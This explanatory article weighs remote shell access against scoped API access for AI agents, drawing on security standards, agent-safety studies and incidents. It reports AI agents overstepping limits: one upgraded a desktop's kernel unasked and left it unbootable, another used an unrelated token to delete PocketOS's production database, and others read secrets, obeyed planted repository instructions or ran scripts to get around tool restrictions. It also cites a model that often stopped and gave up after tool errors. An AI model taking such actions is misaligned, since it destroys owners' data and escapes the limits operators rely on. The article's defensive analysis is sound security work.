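# Security risks of giving AI agents remote shell access compared with scoped API access

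## Remote shells, scoped APIs and AI agents

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions step by step, using tools. Some tools work on the agent's own machine, for instance by editing a file. Others act on another computer, such as by reading a web server's logs, restarting a service or changing a record in a customer database. For that, the agent needs access to the other computer, and the people who run it commonly grant access through a remote shell or a scoped API.

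Operators can give an AI agent a remote shell or scoped API access. A shell is a program that reads commands and runs them. A remote shell is a session in which one computer runs commands sent from another, usually over SSH (Secure Shell), the standard encrypted protocol for this. An API (application programming interface) is the set of operations a service offers to other programs, usually over HTTP, the protocol of the web. Scoped API access is permission to call named operations on named resources of a service. Both kinds of access require the agent's side to present a credential, which is a key, token, password or certificate that a system accepts as proof of permission. A credential's scope is the set of operations and resources it covers.

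In practice, SSH and API access differ mostly in how much they allow. An SSH login usually allows everything the account can do on that machine, while an API token can be limited to a single operation on a single resource if the API supports tokens that narrow and the issuer chooses one.

### The agent loop

A language model outputs text, so developers put ordinary software around it, called the harness, to carry out the tool calls in that text. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains how this works in the company's coding agent, Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls`, which lists the files in a directory. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model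 returns a final answer.

Suppose a user asks an agent why last night's sales report never arrived. With no steps scripted in advance, the model proposes reading the log on the reporting server, and the harness fetches the last hundred lines. These lines show that the disk is full, so the model proposes listing the largest files and then perhaps deleting a few.

In this example, the harness, or another service acting for it, connects to the server. The model only proposes actions, so ordinary code can block them before they run. The harness is also separable from the model. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), the Codex harness can work with any model behind a common interface. A company can therefore replace the model without changing any permissions, including those that someone judged acceptable only for the old model.

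A tool's output matters as much as the requests an agent sends to it. Whatever the tool returns becomes part of the model's input, including log lines, web pages and comments that strangers wrote.

### From key to command

If the agent uses SSH, the harness connects to sshd, the program on the reporting server that waits for logins. OpenBSD's *sshd*, the manual page for the OpenSSH version, describes the login process. The server presents its public key, which the client compares with a stored copy to confirm that it has reached the right machine. The two sides agree on a session key and encrypt the rest of the connection. The client then authenticates with a password or, commonly for automated jobs, a key pair. The client keeps the private key, while the server stores the public key in a file listing the keys that can be used to log in to a particular account.

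Once the client has proved that it holds the private key, it asks to open an interactive shell or run a single command. The server program switches to the account's ordinary privileges, sets up its environment, moves to its home directory and passes the command to the account's shell. In the protocol, the command is just a string. *The Secure Shell (SSH) Connection Protocol* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) defines a session as "a remote execution of a program", which may be a shell, an application or a system command. It requires "normal precautions" against unauthorised commands but does not specify them there.

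*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) distinguishes authentication, which verifies the identity of whoever makes a request, from authorisation, which grants access to certain information. When an agent logs in with a plain SSH key, sshd checks whether the key is valid for the account. After login, each time a command tries to open a file, the operating system compares the account's identity with the file's permissions. This check concerns the account, so an agent whose account may delete sales reports can delete all of them, and the operating system has no information about whether the user asked for that.

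In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) trace this coarseness to access control lists, which record beside each resource who may use it. Someone has to keep those lists up to date, so designers attach permissions to stable things like user accounts rather than to individual running programs. An administrator can create a separate account for the agent, but every run of the agent still has the same permissions, whether its task is to read one log or to rebuild the database. Administrators can also restrict a key, for example by permitting only one command or setting an expiry date, but keys have no such restrictions by default.

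### From token to operation

OAuth 2.0 is the standard framework for giving a program limited access to an HTTP service. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) first describes the practice OAuth was meant to replace, in which people gave an outside application their password. The application had to store the password and gained far more access than it needed. The owner could cut it off only by changing the password, which also cut off every other application that used it. A user who gives an agent a personal login recreates most of these problems.

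Hardt's example is a printing service that needs someone's photos from a photo-sharing site. Under OAuth, the owner of the photos logs in to an authorisation server trusted by the photo site and approves the request, so the printing service never sees the password. The server then issues the printing service an access token, a string that stands for a particular scope and lifetime.

For the missing sales report, the harness could hold a token scoped to reading logs. It sends an HTTP request that names the log and carries the token in a header. Before answering, the server with the log must validate the token and confirm that it has not expired and that its scope covers the requested resource. If the model then proposes deleting files, the harness has to send another request, which the server also checks. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines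 a standard refusal, with status code 403 "Forbidden" and the error name `insufficient_scope`. The API may also have no operation for deleting files.

The server therefore decides whether to allow each operation by comparing the request with what the token permits. How much protection this gives depends on the service. OAuth requires the server to check the scope but lets each service define its own scopes, as Jones and Hardt point out, and there is no central registry of them. A service that offers one scope covering everything still conforms to the standard. The tokens Jones and Hardt describe are also *bearer* tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, so a thief can use a stolen one until it expires or someone revokes it. Scope checks also can't detect a bad reason for a request, so a token that permits refunds also permits refunds to the wrong customer.

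### Least privilege, ambient authority and the confused deputy

The standard advice on permissions, also from Saltzer and Schroeder, is the principle of least privilege: every program and user should work with only the permissions the job needs. A program that summarises a log should be able to read that log, but not change it or read the payroll file in the next directory.

People usually depart from that principle without noticing through ambient authority, which means permissions that a program has because of where it runs, without requesting or naming them. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) gives the example of an agent running in a container (an isolated environment for a program) that also holds credentials for Amazon's cloud. Any command the agent runs there can use those credentials to open the company's storage, even if the task is to review a stranger's code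 and nobody decided that code review should include access to storage.

Goel also tested this with a small agent built on GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, running each of four scenarios ten times without safeguards. In the scenario about ambient authority, the agent reached secrets in its environment variables, the settings that programs inherit when they start, in all ten runs. Goel designed the scenarios to bring out such behaviour, so the result is evidence that it happens easily but gives little indication of how often it happens in ordinary use.

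Prompt injection is text in a file, page or message that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a comment in a code repository might tell the agent to forget its task and delete all files. In Goel's experiment, the agent followed instructions planted in repository files in nine runs out of ten. Newer models may well resist more of these attempts, but training alone may not end them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents need to act on some of the text they find. An agent learns to use a tool by reading its documentation, and if the issue it has to summarise depends on another issue, it may sensibly read both. An attack differs from these cases in who wrote the text and how far it changes the task, and current agents have poor information about who wrote what they read.

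A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its own permissions for someone who lacks them. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from the computer company Tymshare. A compiler there kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the operators gave it permission to write in that directory, which also held the company's billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

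According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the operators, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. The code that wrote output files was correct until someone gave the compiler an extra permission, and foreseeing the problem would have required checking every place where the compiler wrote a file.

An agent is in the compiler's position whenever it holds its operator's credentials and takes requests or text from other people. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives such a scenario. A company gives an agent broad write access to install security patches. An insider without administrator rights asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent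 does both. The attack works without hidden text because the agent has permission to do what the insider asks.

### Mistakes, misleading text and unapproved means

Harm from an agent's access can start in three ways. The agent may make a mistake, such as misreading an ambiguous request or taking the production database for the test copy. It may be misled by text it reads, as in prompt injection. Or it may understand the task and encounter no hostile text, but pursue the task by means nobody approved. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime. The agent avoids reboots by disabling security updates, which improves uptime but makes the system easier to break into.

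Studies of agent security do not always cover all three. Goel assumes agents that are "benign but fallible", which covers mistakes and misleading text but leaves little room for an agent that knowingly gets around a restriction to finish its job. One of Goel's results comes close to that case. In a scenario where the agent only needed to read and write files, and had tools for that, it used the shell instead in four runs out of ten. This did no damage, but it suggests that an agent with a broad tool will sometimes use it where a narrow one would do.

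The three are worth distinguishing because they have different remedies. A filter that catches planted instructions does not stop an agent from using the wrong file path. Clearer instructions prevent some misunderstandings, but a stranger's text may still override them, and the uptime agent had no trouble understanding its instructions. Withholding a permission works against all three, since the server refuses the action whatever led to it. However, this does not prevent misuse of the permissions an agent needs. An agent that must be able to delete old reports can delete the wrong ones.

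### Permissions written for scripts

Companies have run programs with excessive permissions for decades, mostly without serious consequences. A backup script, for example, may run under an account that can read every file on the machine, but anyone can inspect the script and see that it only copies files to the backup server each night. Its other permissions go unused unless someone alters the script or exploits a bug in it.

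Christodorescu and colleagues write that with an agent there is "no fixed program to analyze", because the agent in effect writes a new one for each task. They contrast this with a phone app, whose developer knows what the app is for and can request permissions to match. In their example, an agent must comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, to announce that some work is finished. Least privilege here means access to that issue and its comment box, and nothing else in GitLab. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right permissions change. Nobody could have listed the permissions for each task when installing the agent, so in practice people tend to grant enough for any task that might come up. The agent then has all of those permissions at every step, including when something goes wrong.

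Testing an agent is less informative than testing a script because the same prompt can lead the agent to different actions, so a clean trial run does not guarantee that the next run will be clean. Even a low error rate per command can make an error likely over a long task. If an agent made an error in 1% of steps, and the errors were independent, a 100-step task would contain at least one error with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real errors are not independent, and most are harmless.

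An agent can sometimes be safer than a script. A script with an empty variable in the wrong place will delete the wrong directory, while an agent may notice that something looks odd and stop to ask. An administrator cannot count on this, though, and has to set permissions on the assumption that the agent will sometimes miss the error.

The six agencies conclude that organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many coding agents could not work on those terms without careful arrangements, because running a project's tests means running commands. Goel accepts that such an agent needs a shell and attributes much of the danger to the keys in its environment, the internal services it can reach over the network, and a shared file system it can write to.

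## How permission to log in becomes permission to run any command

After a successful login, an SSH server usually starts a shell, which accepts commands in a language with variables, conditions and loops. Users can pass one program's output to the next, or save a series of commands in a file to run later. Whoever grants the login therefore has no list of actions to choose from. A server with 1,000 installed programs allows a billion possible three-program chains, before counting options and file names.

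An agent with API access can also combine operations, in any order and as often as the service allows. But it combines them on its own side, and the service checks each call as it arrives. With a shell, the harness can send a whole program as one piece of text. The server runs the program, and the only checks while it runs are the operating system's checks of the account's permissions.

Sending single commands instead of opening an interactive session changes little, because the account's shell interprets those too, and one command can contain all the loops and chains of an interactive session. The SSH standard by Ylonen and Lonvick also has a narrower request, which starts a subsystem predefined on the server, such as file transfer.

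The same standard also lets a client ask the server to open a connection to another computer and relay the traffic. If the server allows it, an agent with a login can reach machines that accept connections only from that server, such as an internal database.

### The account behind every command

A command that prints the date runs under the same account as one that deletes a year of records. The US standards institute NIST wrote in its 2015 guidance, *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)*, that accounts that programs reach with SSH keys often grant far more access than needed, such as running any command or copying files to any directory. NIST gives no figures for how often this happens, and some organisations have surely restricted that access since then.

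Programs can also start other programs, which normally run under the same account and receive a copy of the first program's environment variables, including any secrets in them. Permission to run one program can therefore amount to permission to run many. For example, a tool that runs a project's tests executes whatever code the tests contain, so an agent that is allowed to edit the project and run its tests can run its own code, even if its harness offers no general shell.

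Administrators sometimes use sudo to limit what an account can do. Sudo lets an ordinary user run chosen commands as someone else, usually the administrator. Arch Linux's copy of the sudo manual warns that a program started through sudo "is free to do whatever it pleases", which includes running other programs. The list of permitted commands controls which programs sudo starts, but not what they do afterwards. Sudo has options for blocking or checking further programs, though some software malfunctions under them. The manual says that permitting only programs that cannot start others is "often unworkable" because so many programs can. Rules that filter commands by their text have the same problem, since a permitted program may still start others.

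### Administrator rights and stored credentials

On an ordinary account, file permissions still limit the agent. It may be able to read the web server's logs and write in its own directory, but not replace the operating system. Linux's administrator account, root, bypasses most of those checks. With root, an agent can read nearly every file, install software, create accounts and change how the machine starts. It can also change the rules meant to restrict it, since those rules are usually files on the same machine. Some systems have additional rules that restrict even root, but the dependable limits are mostly outside the machine, in network firewalls and the permissions that other machines enforce.

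According to NIST, SSH typically gives people and automated processes elevated privileges, often at root level. Many servers refuse direct logins as root, but administrators log in under another name and then use sudo to run commands as root. Someone therefore has to check what privileges the agent's account can gain after login, as well as the account's name.

The files on a machine may include credentials for other machines. A person can protect a private SSH key with a passphrase, which encrypts the key file, but an automated job runs when nobody is there to type it. NIST notes that keys for automated access are therefore usually stored on disk unencrypted. Writing the passphrase into a script would add little protection, because anyone who could read the key could probably read the script too.

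One login can lead to others in this way. When NIST wrote its guidance, some large companies had hundreds of thousands or even millions of SSH keys for automated access, and many organisations did not know how many they had or who held copies. Some keys allowed logins from test systems to production systems. Together, the keys formed "webs of trust", through which an intruder on one machine could spread to many others. An organisation that doesn't know what keys it has can't work out how far an agent's access reaches by examining only the server the agent logs in to.

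NIST had human intruders in mind, but an agent can follow the same path without hostile intent if it finds a credential that would help it finish a task. The credential doesn't have to be an SSH key. Slashdot reports that a coding agent had found an API token in the PocketOS deletion, in which car rental companies lost their reservations. Moving secrets off the machine closes this path, but many machines still hold them.

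### Buck Shlegeris's desktop

In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lost the use of a desktop computer in roughly this way. His agent was a small program that let Anthropic's model Claude run shell commands and read their output. Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode, installs updates that the PC could never reboot* reprints his post describing what happened.

Shlegeris did not know his desktop's local address, so he asked the agent to connect, under the username buck, to the computer on his network that accepted SSH connections. He walked away, forgot about it, and returned ten minutes later to find that the agent had located the machine, logged in and carried on. It had looked at the system information and decided to upgrade various software, including the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The upgrade was slow, so the agent investigated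 why. When the upgrade finished, the machine was still not using the new kernel, so the agent edited the configuration of the boot loader, the program that starts the operating system. Shlegeris was "amused enough to just let it continue", and the computer ended up unable to start.

He asked the agent to find a computer and log in to it. He did not mention upgrades, and the agent could have fulfilled the request by logging in and disconnecting, without changing the desktop.

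The account allowed much more. Replacing a kernel and editing boot settings normally require administrator rights on Linux, so the account must have had them or been able to get them without Shlegeris stepping in. He does not explain how. He probably set up his everyday account for his own convenience, as most people do, and the agent had the same rights when it logged in as him.

The agent chose everything it did after the login. There was no attacker, and nothing in his account suggests that misleading text steered the agent. Most of its steps would make sense for someone whose job was to maintain the machine, such as upgrading old software, finding out why the upgrade was slow, and making the new kernel take effect. The agent's mistake was taking on that job at all. After that, it had a reason for each step, and neither the harness nor the desktop stopped it.

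Shlegeris also contributed to the outcome, since he noticed the activity and let it run. But he says the agent had already edited the boot settings by then, so stopping it might not have saved the machine. An account without administrator rights would have prevented the upgrade. A harness that ended the task after the first successful login would have prevented both the upgrade and the agent's looking around.

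This is one man's account of what happened on his own computer, with a home-made agent and a model that is now old, so it isn't evidence of how often agents do this. But it shows that an agent given a harmless request can break a machine without malice or a software flaw, using only the access its owner gave it.

### Goel's taxonomy and experiment

Goel describes an agent as a tuple A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the model, T the set of tools, E the environment in which they run and P the agent's authority. Risk arises when P exceeds what the task needs and spreads through calls to the tools in T. This description fits the desktop case well because Shlegeris's agent had few tools but had the authority to administer a desktop.

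Goel sorts the resulting risks into six categories, which overlap:

- *Capability–intent mismatch*: the agent's tools can do more than its purpose requires, as when a code reviewer has a shell and uses it to read files outside the review.
- *Ambient authority leakage*: the excess comes from the surroundings, such as cloud credentials in the agent's container.
- *Indirect secret exposure*: a secret escapes by a side route. A build job might fail, for instance, and write an API key into an error log.
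- *State persistence and propagation*: a change outlasts the task, such as an edit to a configuration file that later affects production.
- *Prompt injection and instruction override*: planted text leads the agent to call its tools for someone else.
- *Composition and chaining*: steps that are harmless separately do damage together.

Scoped APIs do not rule out any of these. Goel gives the example of an agent that can start a team's build pipeline, the automated system that tests and deploys its code. The agent may run in a tight sandbox, while the pipeline runs with production credentials and permission to deploy. Goel calls this privilege amplification. Starting the pipeline can be a single named API operation, but if the pipeline then runs a script the agent wrote, the agent can do about as much as it could with a shell on the pipeline's machine.

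The GPT-5.1 agent in Goel's experiment had five tools for reading files, writing files, running shell commands, making web requests and starting a pipeline. Goel ran each scenario ten times without safeguards and ten times with a safeguard chosen for it, for 80 runs in all. Goel counted a run as unsafe if the agent went beyond the scope of the task, for instance by using a privileged tool unnecessarily, reading secrets or sending data out.

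| Scenario | Safeguard | Unsafe runs without it | Unsafe runs with it | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File tools suffice, but a shell is available | List of allowed tools | 40% | 0% | 70% | 60% | +36.4 s |
| Repository files contain planted instructions | Content filter | 90% | 50% | 100% | 100% | +3,218.6 s |
| Environment variables hold secrets | Clearing the environment | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | +22.7 s |
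| A pipeline script sends secrets out | Policy check | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | −207.9 s |

"Unsafe" covers different behaviors here. In the scenario where it meant using the shell when the file tools sufficed, the agent leaked no secrets in any run. In the other three scenarios, the agent leaked secrets as often as it behaved unsafely.

An agent cannot use a tool that is missing from its list, or read a secret from an environment that no longer contains it, so zeros in those two rows are close to guaranteed. The content filter had to tell hostile text from legitimate text, which Goel says is hard when planted instructions sit in material relevant to the task, and half the runs were still unsafe. The filter also added almost 54 minutes, which Goel attributes to the agent retrying around the blocked content. The policy check brought unsafe runs to zero and saved time because the agent made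 fewer exploratory calls. That is encouraging, but Goel tried it on only one synthetic scenario.

Ten runs per cell is very few. If the true rate of unsafe behaviour with the policy check were 26%, all ten runs would still be clean about one time in twenty. The fall in completed tasks from 70% to 60% is a difference of one run, so it is weak evidence that removing the shell made the agent less useful. Goel also tested only one model, and another might have done better in every row that had no safeguard.

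### Whether a well-behaved model is enough

Companies give human administrators root access to important servers and rely largely on their judgement, so perhaps they could give a sufficiently careful model a shell on the same terms. If the model always took the narrowest action that would do the job, its other permissions would do no harm because it would not use them.

Two studies from 2026 tested whether models behave like this. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 simulated tasks. The agent can complete each task with any of six tools, three of them ordinary and three with higher privileges. For example, an agent asked to change an employee's manager can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The main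 measure is how often, within five turns, the agent uses a high-privilege tool before it has tried every ordinary one.

Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made this more common. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in only 5 tasks, but did so in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. Tasks about servers and cloud services, which are closest to what people do over SSH, had some of the highest rates. Claude's rate was 7.1% in those tasks and zero in business tasks.

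Yang and colleagues also tested whether general safety training reduces unnecessary high-privilege use. They trained two small models to refuse harmful requests, and the training worked for that purpose. The harmfulness score of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of unnecessary high-privilege use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model's rate fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. Refusing harmful requests and using no more privilege than a legitimate task needs appear to be separate skills. Training aimed directly at the second skill worked better, lowering one small model's rate of unnecessary high-privilege use to about 19%.

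Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same tasks on eight models in October 2026. Their results are the best evidence for trusting a good model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a high-privilege tool too early in 1.5% of tasks and GPT-5.2 in 5.7%, and both are older than today's best models. But Claude completed only 19.9% of the tasks, partly because of this caution. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and stopped to report the problem. The owner of a production server may want it to stop there.

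The low figures come from the main measure, which excludes uses of a high-privilege tool after the agent has tried all three ordinary ones, even though retrying any of those would have succeeded. When every use was counted, the rates were 7.9% for Claude and 16.0% for GPT-5.2.

Parkinson and colleagues then labeled each tool's description with how powerful the tool was, for example "administer, cost 9/10". Early use of high-privilege tools fell substantially on most models, but often the agent only tried the ordinary tools first and escalated afterwards. Combining the labels with an instruction to follow least privilege worked better. On one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, the share of tasks completed without any high-privilege tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels are easy to add alongside enforcement but can't replace it.

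One of the study's control conditions replaced the privilege labels with notes about each tool's typical response time, which have nothing to do with security. Claude's use of high-privilege tools rose from 7.9% of tasks to 17.1%, perhaps partly because it gave up less often. An operator who has tested an agent and found it careful could therefore change its behaviour with an edit that seems irrelevant.

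Neither study gave the agents a real shell, and a shell makes restraint harder to support. The benchmark's narrow and broad options are separate tools with separate descriptions, so a model can compare them and an operator can label them. In a shell, reading one log and rewriting the boot settings go through the same tool. However, the benchmark makes ordinary tools fail on purpose, so its rates probably overstate how often a good model would overreach when those tools work.

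A simple sum shows what a better model can contribute. For each action *a* that the agent's access permits, let *p*(*a*) be the probability that it wrongly takes that action during a task, and *L*(*a*) the resulting loss. If losses simply add up, the expected loss per task is

Σ *p*(*a*) · *L*(*a*), summed over all permitted actions.

A more careful model makes harmful actions less likely, while narrower access makes some of them impossible. As an invented example, suppose an agent would wrongly delete a $5 million database once in 100,000 tasks, an expected loss of $50 per task. A model a hundred times more careful reduces that loss to 50 cents, and an account that cannot delete the database reduces it to zero. For many jobs, 50 cents would be a fair price for the usefulness of a shell. But an operator can inspect an account's permissions, whereas nobody can measure a probability of one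 in ten million by testing.

Some of the danger does not depend on how the model behaves. A thief who copies the private key can use the agent's login without involving the agent. In Goel's notation, replacing M with a better model does not change P. A well-behaved agent can also misunderstand what its owner wants, as Shlegeris's agent probably did when it began maintaining his computer.

Operators can therefore rely heavily on an agent's good behaviour where the possible losses are moderate, but much less where a single wrong command could ruin a business. Even a careless agent with a full shell can do little harm on a machine that holds no credentials or valuable data, has no route to other systems, and takes a few minutes to rebuild.

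## Choosing between a shell and an API for a given job

Anyone deciding what access to give an agent usually knows what job it is for. That is enough to start with, if they take these steps in order:

1. List the operations the job needs, such as restarting a service or reading its log.
2. Name the targets of each operation, meaning the particular servers, databases or records.
3. Check whether an API already offers those operations on those targets.
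4. Ask what the worst call that the credential permits would do, even if the job never needs that call.
5. Consider a shell only if nobody can list the operations in advance, or if no API offers them and building one would cost too much.

The shell is the last option to consider because it can do almost any job. Someone who first asks whether a shell would work will nearly always find that it would, and may never check what else it would let the agent do.

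*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's 2020 book on secure systems, gives similar advice for human engineers and ordinary scripts. It recommends small, single-purpose APIs over "open-ended interactive interfaces". It notes that most administrative work on production machines consists of well-defined tasks, such as installing a package or changing a configuration file, yet people often do that work in an open-ended SSH session.

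Step 4 takes the most judgement. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest rating an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. In their sample ratings, Barrett and colleagues separate reading and writing data from "infrastructure access", the power to bypass normal controls. This includes logging in to a machine over SSH. They rate infrastructure access as high risk even on systems whose data is open to the whole company, because whoever has it can also reduce the logging or take the service down.

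### An invented example with 20 servers

Suppose a company runs its booking service on 20 identical servers. The service sometimes hangs, and the company wants an agent to read the logs and restart the service where necessary. An API grant limited to these two operations on these servers permits 40 pairs of operation and server, and a reviewer can read the whole list in a minute. If the agent misreads a log and concludes that it should clear some disk space, it has no API call that does this, so it has to tell someone instead.

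A reviewer could never finish a comparable list for an administrator login on the same 20 servers. The login allows both operations, but it also lets the agent delete the logs, replace the booking program or create new accounts, for example.

The 40 pairs still leave some risk. Reading a log does not disturb the service, but logs may contain customers' details, and customers can write text into them, for instance in the name field of a booking. Restarting one server interrupts it for perhaps a minute while the other 19 keep running. But each restart is within the token's scope, so the agent could restart all 20 at once, which would take the booking service offline. It could have a plausible reason to do so. If a shared database slows down, the same error appears in all 20 logs, and a restart is the only remedy the agent has.

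Step 4 therefore has to cover sequences of calls as well as single ones. Here the company can add a limit of two restarts in any ten minutes. Restarting all 20 servers then takes ten batches, and the last batch starts 90 minutes after the first. In general, with *N* servers and at most *k* restarts every *T* minutes, the last batch starts

(⌈*N*/*k*⌉ − 1) · *T* minutes after the first,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. As long as each server comes back within ten minutes, at least 18 of the 20 are always running.

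Sometimes a restart does harm, for example when a faulty configuration file stops the service from starting again. The limit slows that damage but does not prevent it. Someone who notices after 25 minutes has lost six servers instead of 20. However, the limit also means that an urgent restart of every server takes an hour and a half. A limit of five restarts every ten minutes would cut that to 30 minutes but could leave only 15 servers running, so the right limit depends on how much spare capacity the company has.

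A rate limit has to apply where the requests arrive, outside the agent's control. Barrett and colleagues recommend a central rate limiter built independently of the automation it restrains. Each server accepts a change only with the limiter's signed approval. With this design, a bug in the automation probably won't disable the limiter too. The limiter can also pace reboots and software updates. A limit on restarts would achieve little if the agent had an administrator login, because the agent could stop the service some other way.

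### Building a small API

Step 3 will often fail for in-house software like this booking service, which may have no API for restarts. The company can then build one. Barrett and colleagues compare several ways of doing a similar job, in which an automated program sends a new configuration file to a set of web servers and restarts them.

| Method | Operations exposed | Probably exists already? | Complexity | Quality of audit records | Supports least privilege? |
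|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SSH login | Many | Yes | High | Poor | Poorly |
| Software update system | Varies | Yes | High | Good | Varies |
| SSH key tied to one script | Few | No | Low | Good | Well |
| Small HTTP service | Few | No | Medium | Good | Well |

An ordinary shell login is common because it needs little new code. But it means that a bug in the automation, or a thief with the automation's credentials, could take down every web server at once.

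The script in the third row accepts a configuration file, checks it and restarts the web server, and whoever holds the key can do nothing else. SSH can therefore be as narrow as an API, and the danger comes from the general-purpose shell that usually accompanies it. Two such scripts would be enough for the 20 servers. Barrett and colleagues warn that the method gets awkward as the number of operations grows, so an agent with dozens of operations would need an HTTP service. Coding agents have made small programs like these easier to write than they were in 2020, but a person still has to review them because they enforce the limit on what the agent can do.

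### The PocketOS deletion

A coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database on 24 April 2026. PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles, and it kept the database on Railway, a cloud hosting company.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes an agent that was doing a routine task in the staging environment, the copy of the system used for testing. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for an API token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it in a single API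 call, and the production database was gone nine seconds later.

The backups were lost too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

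Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, three days after the deletion, according to an update from Crane quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists a 30-hour outage, but this may be a misreading. Crane said he had been waiting 30 hours to hear whether Railway could recover the data, and by then his customers were working again from the old copy.

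Railway's account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's on the main events but not on the tokens. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root". According to Abdelwahab, Railway had four levels of access: tokens for a whole account, tokens for one workspace, tokens for one project (which could be limited to a single environment), and OAuth, in which the user grants particular permissions. PocketOS's token covered a whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens "didn't make it obvious which one to pick" and that the easiest path led to excessive access.

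Each of them seems partly right. Narrower tokens existed, but Abdelwahab describes them as limiting where the holder can act, and mentions choosing individual permissions only for OAuth. Crane needed a token to manage domains, presumably including the production system's. A project token that covered production might also have been able to delete the production volume. A narrower token would have been certain to help only if it excluded that volume or didn't allow deleting volumes.

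Railway delayed volume deletions made in its web dashboard by 48 hours, during which the user could cancel, but carried out deletions made through the API immediately. Abdelwahab explains that deployment scripts had always relied on the API to run whatever an authenticated caller requested. That difference makes some sense if people make mistakes in the dashboard while scripts do only what somebody wrote and tested. But the agent made the kind of mistake a person makes, and it did so through the API. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

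Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, and it replied that it had guessed only staging would be affected and had not checked. A model's later explanation of its own action is weak evidence of what caused the action, though Crane calls the reply a confession. It is better established that PocketOS was paying for a leading model and had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration, and that neither prevented the deletion.

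Step 4 might have. The token was created only for operations on domains, but the worst call it permitted would destroy the production database and its backups. Crane says he did not know this and would never have stored the token if he had. A reviewer therefore can't infer what a token permits from what it was created for. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing permissions by attempting various actions under a given role, including bulk reads and deletions, and comparing the results with what the role should allow. A reviewer would have to do this on a test system.

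Besides API access, the agent could also search files and send requests from a developer's machine, which is how it found and used the token. Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's tool server instead, where the user chooses which projects the agent can reach and no token is stored on the disk. That would remove much of the danger. But Abdelwahab's claim that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" because the tools are predefined is too strong. The agent with 20 servers has only two predefined tools, and it can still take the booking service offline if there is no limit on restarts.

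### Operations that run code

An API is narrow only if both its token and its operations are narrow in scope. Some operations sound minor but can trigger almost any action. In Goel's example, an agent could start a build pipeline, which then ran with production credentials.

In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) at ServiceNow tested agents on their company's platform, which businesses use to handle IT support requests. One type of agent had no shell, only a fixed list of tools for particular operations. In 12 tasks, none of these tools could fetch the data the agent needed, so it used them to store a script on the platform and run it there to get the data. The researchers write that the restriction had "redirected the action into a less auditable form".

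A reviewer should therefore check whether any operation on the list accepts code or causes code to run. Pipelines and scheduled jobs are obvious candidates. Configuration files are easier to miss, but many can name a program to start. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their web server example, where an intruder who controls the automation could take over the web servers by sending a harmful configuration file. They suggest that a separate party sign each file, so the program delivering the files cannot make up its own. Without such a check, it is safest to treat the operation as a shell with all the permissions of the account that runs the code.

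### Repairs and software without an API

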